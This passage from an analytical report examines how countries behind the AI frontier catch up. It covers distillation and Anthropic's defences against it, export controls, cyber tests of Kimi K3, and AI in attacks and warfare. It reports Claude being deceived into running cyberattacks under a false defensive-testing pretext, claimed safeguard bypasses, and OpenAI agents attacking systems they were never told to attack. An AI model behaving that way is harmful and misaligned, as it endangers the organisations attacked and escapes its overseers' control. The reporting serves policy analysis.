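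### Which data could shorten a lag?

Buying post-training data could probably shorten China's lag by some months. Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that it lets Chinese laboratories skip months of development. Cai works in the business, and nobody seems to have measured the effect, but his claim fits the rapid improvement of Chinese coding models. It would be hard to overtake the leaders this way, because American laboratories have often already used the data that is on sale to everyone.

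Other followers could afford the data more easily than the chips to use it. A thousand copied websites at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, a twelfth of India's budget for foundation models. But a model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds. Sarvam 105B succeeds 1.5% of the time on Terminal-Bench Hard, which suggests it would need about 67 attempts for each success on work of that difficulty, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air would need about five. Sarvam would do better to start with easier tasks, but it would still need more computing power than Z.ai to reach the same level.

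The best investment for Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria is probably collecting text and speech in their own languages. This data would make adapted foreign models more useful to their citizens, even if the countries' lag in general capability stayed the same.

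## How do followers learn from the leaders' models, and can that be stopped?

Chinese laboratories train models that come close to American ones with far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI used roughly 11 times as much for GPT-5, though it labels the OpenAI figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150.0.

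Followers can save this much partly because the leaders have already paid for the experiments that failed. The leaders' knowledge spreads through published research, open-weight models, distillation, staff changing employers, and theft. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and some are much easier to stop than others.

### Papers, open weights, people and theft

Published research spreads methods within days, though a laboratory may need months to get a new method working. Followers probably learn many basic methods this way but few of the newest ones, because American frontier developers now disclose little about their biggest models. The US government couldn't stop methods from spreading this way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and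 34% in the United States in 2025.

An open-weight release transfers a complete model as fast as the file downloads. National models in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria get most of their general ability from these releases. Chinese laboratories gain less from them because they now make most of the best open-weight models themselves.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which approaches failed. The evidence that followers learn this way is mostly anecdotal. The UAE's K2 team has an office in Silicon Valley, where it can hire experienced people. Yandex has lost some of its language-model staff to OpenAI.

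Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest route. A follower could even get a model that the leader has not yet released, but it would need enough chips to run it and would fall behind again when the leader built its next model. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood warned that Chinese efforts to take American AI technology could escalate until China's security services gave them substantial support.

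The main accusations of 2026 are about training on models' answers rather than stealing their weights. A model trained on another's answers has its own weights and learns mainly the skills that those answers cover. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations overstates this when he says in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* that China is "in effect, stealing the weights".

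### What distillation can transfer

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is a looser use of the term. Distillation originally meant training one model to match the probabilities that another assigned to its possible outputs. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough information for that.

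The most valuable answers include the teacher's written reasoning, because the student can then learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself. A stronger model can also grade the student's attempts or write practice tasks for it. Much of this is ordinary practice. American companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Lambert thinks model-written text is arguably researchers' most useful day-to-day tool for improving a model.

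Copying has limits. Training on answers from some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse. Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. Distillation can give a laboratory a better starting point, but the laboratory still needs chips for this stage.

Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for a laboratory that can't buy enough chips. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that chip controls also limit distillation, because collecting and using a model's answers on a large scale takes advanced chips. Both can be right, since a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive but limits what a laboratory can do with the results.

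### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Anthropic made further accusations in June and September. The table shows how many exchanges with Claude it attributed to each company.

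| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The figures cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable ranking, but they do suggest a steep rise. In July, DeepSeek's daily traffic was almost six times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase. In a June letter to senators, Anthropic had attributed only 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba for April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

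The US government took up the issue in April, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

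DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the advisory. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called such claims unfounded and said China's progress came from technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

China's commerce ministry gave a fuller reply. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The double-standard charge has some merit, since artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't rebut the accusation that Chinese companies used fraudulent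 accounts to do it.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The number of exchanges a company collects reflects its effort but doesn't measure how much it learned. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used a similar type of dataset with only 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4. The much larger traffic in July came after V4's release, so it could only have helped later models.

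Lambert concluded that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, and that its effect would be hard to express in months. The security agencies have access to evidence he lacks, but their advisory doesn't measure the effect on the models either.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off three days later and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so it had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5. That could have been enough time to refine K3, since Anthropic saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But training on Fable 5's answers can't account for most of what K3 can do. Moonshot may have learned more from older American models.

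K3's uneven abilities are another clue that it learned from Claude. K3 scored 32% on the hacking test ExploitBench, while the leading American models scored 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers to general and programming questions, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

The explanation is plausible, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may be a counterexample. Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled the cyber skills of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, and US government testers rated it the strongest open-weight model in that field. If the accusation is right, the filters did not keep these skills from spreading. K3 may instead be weak at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into that skill.

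Distilling American models does not by itself prevent China from getting ahead, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed in September that China "can never get ahead" because it does so. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because the company had distilled Sonnet so well. A laboratory can also combine what it copies with its own discoveries, though it would need many such discoveries to overtake the leaders.

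### The new defences

In October Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning. The company controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and restricts persistent abusers, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

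Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of these defences. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but some developers had to change their software.

A 90% cut might still leave a distiller with a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed the earlier ones were, they contained about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 150 to 380 billion, about the amount he considered substantial in February, and a 99% cut would leave 15 to 38 billion, close to the size of Olmo 3's dataset. These figures cover only Claude, and a laboratory that loses access to one American model may be able to learn from another.

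The reported delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are the best sign that the crackdown is working, but both companies, like DeepSeek, are also short of chips, which could also explain the delays. Ahmed forecasts that curbs on distillation could put China nine months behind, up from six or seven, which implies that distillation shortens China's lag by two or three months. That seems a reasonable guess, and no better estimate is available yet.

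Stopping distillation entirely is much harder than reducing it. Lambert thinks that stopping it is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and that no leading laboratory will risk giving up those sales. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, published in May, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's results suggest that the companies themselves can do more, although they would all have to act for the full effect.

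### From Chinese open weights to other countries

When Chinese laboratories gain a new method or ability, other countries soon get it through the models those laboratories publish. Most large Russian models are built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Saudi Arabia's best model is built on MiniMax's M3. India's and Brazil's best-known models depend less on Chinese weights, but companies in both countries can download those weights too.

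This second step is easier than the first. Open-weight reasoning models show their reasoning, so a laboratory in Moscow or Bengaluru can run one on its own chips and learn from its full answers. American defences can't prevent this and can only delay the open-weight models these laboratories learn from. If China's lag grew from seven months to nine, every country that relies on Chinese models would also fall two months further behind.

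Size is already making the newest models harder to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs about 70 of them just to hold the model, or about 18 if it compresses the weights to half a byte each. A large bank or ministry could afford this, but a small university probably couldn't. It could still run smaller models such as Qwen 3.8 27B.

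If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, followers would still have alternatives, but weaker ones. In Epoch AI's data from the first half of 2026, the best open Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. At the frontier's recent pace, that difference is about nine months of progress. The UAE's K2 Horizon is newer than gpt-oss-120b but still behind the best Chinese models.

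### Closed Chinese models and Beijing's draft export controls

Some Chinese companies have started to keep their best models closed. In spring 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service, as it had with Qwen3-Max, while continuing to publish smaller models. Keeping a model closed lets a company charge for access without competing against other firms that host the same weights.

One company's decision to withhold its model weights matters little to followers as long as its rivals keep publishing theirs. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, and three weeks later Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K2.6. Followers would have a serious problem only if all the strongest Chinese laboratories closed their models at about the same time, which a government order could bring about.

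On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

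The exemption protects everyone who has already downloaded Chinese weights. Future releases are less certain, because officials could still refuse permission under simplified licensing. The draft seems to pose a greater risk to private deals such as the one between HUMAIN and MiniMax. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

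The Chinese government also has good reasons to keep releases open. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies and give other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and Russia, a reason to stay on good terms with China. The draft keeps this policy but creates the legal means to change it.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

Depending on American models carries a more immediate risk. In early June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public model with the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. A day later, a well-known figure claimed on X to have bypassed those safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

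On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not easily separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc writes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models instead of chips.

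The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later said that a report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order (MLex, 2026).

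The government also intervened before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer the model only to a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners, all approved by the government.

The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in stages. In the last week of June, it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At first, only American organisations could use Mythos 5, while Anthropic worked with the government to restore access for foreign partners. The government later lifted the limits on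 GPT-5.6 too.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

The direct loss was modest. During those 19 days, a company in São Paulo or Mumbai could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April, so its best available model was about two months old. If the order had covered every American model, the company would have had to switch to an open one such as GLM-5.2, which was about level with the frontier of December 2025. Its lag would have immediately grown to six months. China had less to lose because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, so the order mainly affected friendly and non-aligned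 countries.

### Four scenarios for countries behind the frontier

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, sets out four scenarios for middle powers. They combine how fast the frontier is moving with how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best models and open or cheap ones. The last column of the table applies these scenarios to the countries of the next tier.

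| Scenario | Frontier progress | Gap | What would matter most to these countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Having something the United States needs |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Changing firms and ministries quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiating a good place in the queue |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Steady investment in skills and local uses |

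In Chokepoint World, American companies learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows quickly. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration its best models. The Gulf states would have the most to offer in return for access, since they have money, electricity and sites for data centres. India could offer engineers and a large market. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria would have less to bargain with, and the open models they rely on would fall further behind every month.

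Chatham House warns that countries that bargain for access as junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept its standards and rules. It uses the UAE as an example.

If progress is fast and the gap is small, models are easy to access, and the countries that adopt them fastest benefit most. Training a national model from scratch would then be an especially poor investment, because a better free one would appear within months. If progress is slow and the gap is small, a model that a country adapts today stays useful for years. Brazil's plan would suit this second case well, because it puts more money into business innovation than into AI infrastructure.

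Building models at home makes more sense when progress is slow and the gap is large. The leaders could reserve their best models for close allies, but a patient laboratory in India or Russia would be trying to catch up with a frontier that was advancing more slowly.

The present is closest to the two scenarios with fast progress. Good open models are only about half a year behind the frontier, but the gap would widen if defences against distillation improved, Chinese developers closed their models, or the US or China tightened controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that countries find a position in the AI supply chain that gives them bargaining power, because this helps in almost every scenario and most of all in Chokepoint World. Countries that see no such position for themselves can still keep their options open, for example by storing copies of strong open models.

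## What can a country do, in war and in cyberspace, with models that are months behind?

A country whose models are months behind the frontier can do most of what armies and hackers now do with AI. Russian drones find targets with small vision programs that are years old, and hackers used cheap Chinese models in many of the cyberattacks of autumn 2026. Frontier models have the clearest advantage in harder work, such as turning a flaw in well-defended software into a working attack.

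### Thresholds and relative leads

Some capabilities have an absolute threshold. Once a model is good enough to break into a typical hospital's network, it can do so whether or not better models exist. If American models reach that level in March and Chinese models follow seven months later, the hospital is exposed to Chinese models from October. The hospital's only benefit from the American lead is those seven months to prepare.

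Other outcomes depend on how far one side is ahead of the other. If two air forces use AI to plan their attacks and defences, the one with the better software has an advantage for as long as it stays ahead. The weaker side's software may improve every month without winning it any more battles if the gap in ability stays the same.

Cyberattacks have features of both. An attacker only needs a model good enough to find a flaw that nobody has repaired. But defenders can use a better model to find it first, which is why UK AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time. With a seven-month lead, a software company that repairs a flaw within four months finishes before the attackers' models can find it, but a water utility that takes a year leaves attackers five months to use it.

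### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 provides the best public evidence of how well a lagging model can hack. A week after the model's release in July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
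| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on a simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network, out of 10 | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The ExploitBench tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and a model gets credit for intermediate stages of an attack. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target.

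The simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. K3 took it over in one of ten attempts. This shows that K3 can carry out such an attack by itself, though with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The network was an easy target because it had a deliberate path for the attacker, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access.

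K3's lower reliability matters more to some attackers than to others. If these rates held outside the laboratory, a criminal who attacked 100 similar networks would get into about 10 with K3 and 60 or 70 with the best American models, but 10 might be plenty. A spy agency that needs to get into one specific ministry would care much more about the difference, especially since a failed attempt might alert the ministry.

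The table also overstates the gap for ordinary users. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate set of tests, suggests how soon a follower can reach a threshold. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long attack scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 became the first open-weight model to do so about six months later. But in open-ended research into real software, K3 made progress and produced no verified attacks.

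### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They have not been exploiting new vulnerabilities. A model doesn't have to be near the frontier to help with the attacks described in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, in which tools look for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try lists of weak passwords.

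The FBI gave more detail in an alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free Chinese-made program that directs AI agents through an attack. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects one. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's light Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI examined. The FBI attributed this to their ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

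Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave the attackers a route into more than 2,250 other organisations.

It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from better models. ARTEX came out only in late July 2026, so attackers may have gained a better way to use models they already had. The number of ARTEX installations is also a poor guide. The security firm Censys found 1,465 exposed installations, but only 155 also ran other common attack tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Some of the rest probably belong to people testing their own defences.

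Chinese state hackers, too, seem to prefer cheap models to more capable ones. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack with Kimi K3, China's best model, which the firm's researchers think costs hackers too much to run.

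Russia, which is further behind, does much the same with other countries' models. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. KCSI, a British group that studies intelligence services, describes one case in which malware from a Russian military intelligence unit sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder during an attack and ran the commands it returned. The model had 32 billion parameters and ran on an American company's public service.

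Attackers can also use the leaders' own models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive testing. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group had no lag while the deception worked. But the company can detect and ban such users, whereas nobody can withdraw a downloaded model.

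The NCSC judged in 2025 that, in the period to 2027, only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations. Brazil or Indonesia could download the same DeepSeek model as a Chinese state group, but would get less out of it without similar teams of experienced hackers.

### Drones and armies

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best evidence that much military AI does not need a frontier model. Russia has fielded AI-guided weapons in large numbers despite lagging in generative AI. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that experts at a Russian state-affiliated centre put the country three to five years behind the United States and China, though the latest GigaChat's test results suggest roughly 20 months.

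The most advanced known example is the V2U, a small drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that it is probably fully autonomous. Drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, an image-recognition network that a foreign company published in 2020, to find vehicles and people. The network runs on a small Nvidia module made for robots and similar devices.

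V2Us also seem to fly in groups of six or seven, perhaps by recognising markings on one another's wings, although CSIS presents this as an inference. Their autonomy does not let them reliably tell civilians from military targets. In May 2025, seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and attacked.

The Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that began in volunteers' garages, uses even simpler software. An operator picks a target, and the drone follows the moving, high-contrast shape in its camera image. It can't distinguish a tank from a lorry, but it keeps going if Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link. The basic version cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

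More ambitious projects have done worse. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted AI-controlled swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded any. By August 2025 the company was reportedly close to bankruptcy. In this war, cost and production have mattered more than how sophisticated the AI is.

Supply controls designed to slow the training of large models have little effect on drones that use AI. CSIS traced the AI-related parts in Russian drones and found that American companies made 57% of the processors. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics. Sanctions forbid many of these sales, but small parts with thousands of civilian uses are much harder to keep from a buyer than racks of data-centre chips.

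Large language models have a different role, in offices and headquarters. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military applications. There is much less public evidence about how well these adapted models work than about the drones, which Ukrainian specialists have taken apart.

China's armed forces have also experimented with older foreign models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, then about a year old, to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. There is no public evidence that the tool reached combat units, and stronger Chinese models have since become available. Indian officers have described using AI software to combine sensor reports and identify threats during the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. India therefore started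 using AI in war without a strong language model of its own, ten months before Sarvam released its 105B model.

For all these armies, the models they can run matter more than the models their countries can build. The Indian army could run Kimi K3, which is roughly six months behind the frontier, on about 70 H100s, even though models from the Indian developer Sarvam are probably about two years behind.

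### Which uses need the frontier?

The lag is clearest in finding new vulnerabilities at scale. The leading models took control of their target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, while K3 did so in none. The NCSC still expects attackers to use AI more for scaling up known methods than for finding new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. But the same article describes two critical flaws that researchers had just found with AI's help in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. A state that found such flaws first could secretly use them before anyone fixed them.

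On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had recently found weaknesses in encryption now in use. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details. They are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption, and have brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI助黑客加速入侵美国机构 FBI促加强防范*.

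If Chinese laboratories reach the same ability eight or nine months later, they could find these weaknesses around the summer of 2027. The two companies would have finished their switch just in time, but many banks and ministries probably would not have. Switching also does not protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored. If the weaknesses allow decryption, a lagging country could read those messages once it caught up.

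The effect of a lag on weapons research is more speculative. Designing a new missile or sensor involves long chains of difficult work, where the leading models have their largest advantage. But engineers still have to build and test the result, which usually takes years. A country seven months behind in AI could have the same design tools long before the leader's new weapon entered service.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

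Some people argue that a lead of months could decide the contest if AI takes over most AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possible result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one power to dominate the world. The argument depends on the gap in ability growing quickly while the lag in months stays the same.

Suppose the leader's models become good enough to make its research four times as fast, while the follower is seven months behind and continues at the old pace. Seven months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 28 months at the old pace, and the follower has made seven months' worth. The follower's models are now good enough to speed up its own research, but the gap has grown from seven months' worth of progress to 28.

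This would widen the gap from about 8 points to 33, assuming the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the recent frontier. For comparison, the best public models of late November 2026 are 24 points ahead of GPT-5. If the follower's research then also became four times as fast, the gap would stay at 33 points. If the leader's research kept accelerating, the gap would grow further.

The speed-up could be much smaller than fourfold, because experiments need chips and thousands of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computing power. This is a good reason to doubt an explosive take-off, but it doesn't help the followers much, since they have fewer chips.

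A lead of months in AI models is probably too short to let a country dominate China, Russia or India, which all have nuclear weapons. To dominate any of them, the leader would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting nearly all of those weapons before they reached its cities. That would probably take large numbers of new sensors and interceptors. Factories would need years to make them, and within months the follower would have models as good as those used to design the equipment.

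This reply is weakest on cyberattacks, because they need no factories. A much better model might find a way to disable an enemy's command systems. But the attacker could not fully rehearse the attack, and could face nuclear retaliation if part of it failed.

A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear-armed follower. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil have no nuclear weapons, but the United States could already defeat them in a conventional war without better AI. The argument for a decisive lead is much stronger if the leader can keep its methods and models secret while its research keeps accelerating. The follower might then take years instead of months to catch up, which would give the leader enough time to build the weapons too.

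## How long could the leaders slow down before a follower caught up?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. He gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has greatly sped up the building of its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger.

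Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He fears that those projects would take the risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that China could end up able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, partly by maintaining the restrictions on chip sales.

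Neither government welcomed Amodei's essay. Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese complaint has some merit, because Amodei's plan asks the United States to hold China back before eventually cooperating with it.

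Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Amodei announced in his second essay, on 30 November, that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but the American lead shrinks by that much only if the other American companies wait too. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes.

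### The simple arithmetic

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a speed s, while the follower advances at a speed r. Both speeds are fractions of the leader's former pace. The follower closes the gap by r − s months' worth of progress every month, so it catches up after

T = L / (r − s)

The table applies this to a seven-month lead.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Time until the follower catches up | Delay to the leader's progress by then |
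|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halt) | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1/2 | 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3/4 | 1 | 28 months | 7 months |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Never | No limit |

In the second row, the leader makes seven months' worth of progress in 14 months, so it reaches each new level up to seven months later than it would have at full speed. The first three rows give the same total delay. However quickly a leader uses up its lead, it can't gain more time than the lead itself against a follower at full speed. This is the limit Amodei describes, and it would leave him short of the extra year or two he wants, even if unreleased models make the true American lead eight or nine months.

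The last two rows show how much depends on the follower's speed, which the leader's choices can affect. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If American laboratories produced new models more slowly, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

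The same reasoning applies if American companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for six more months of safety testing. Chinese laboratories would then get fresh material six months later, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even grow.

### Gan's model of a follower that copies

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this dependence into an equation. In its simplest form, it is

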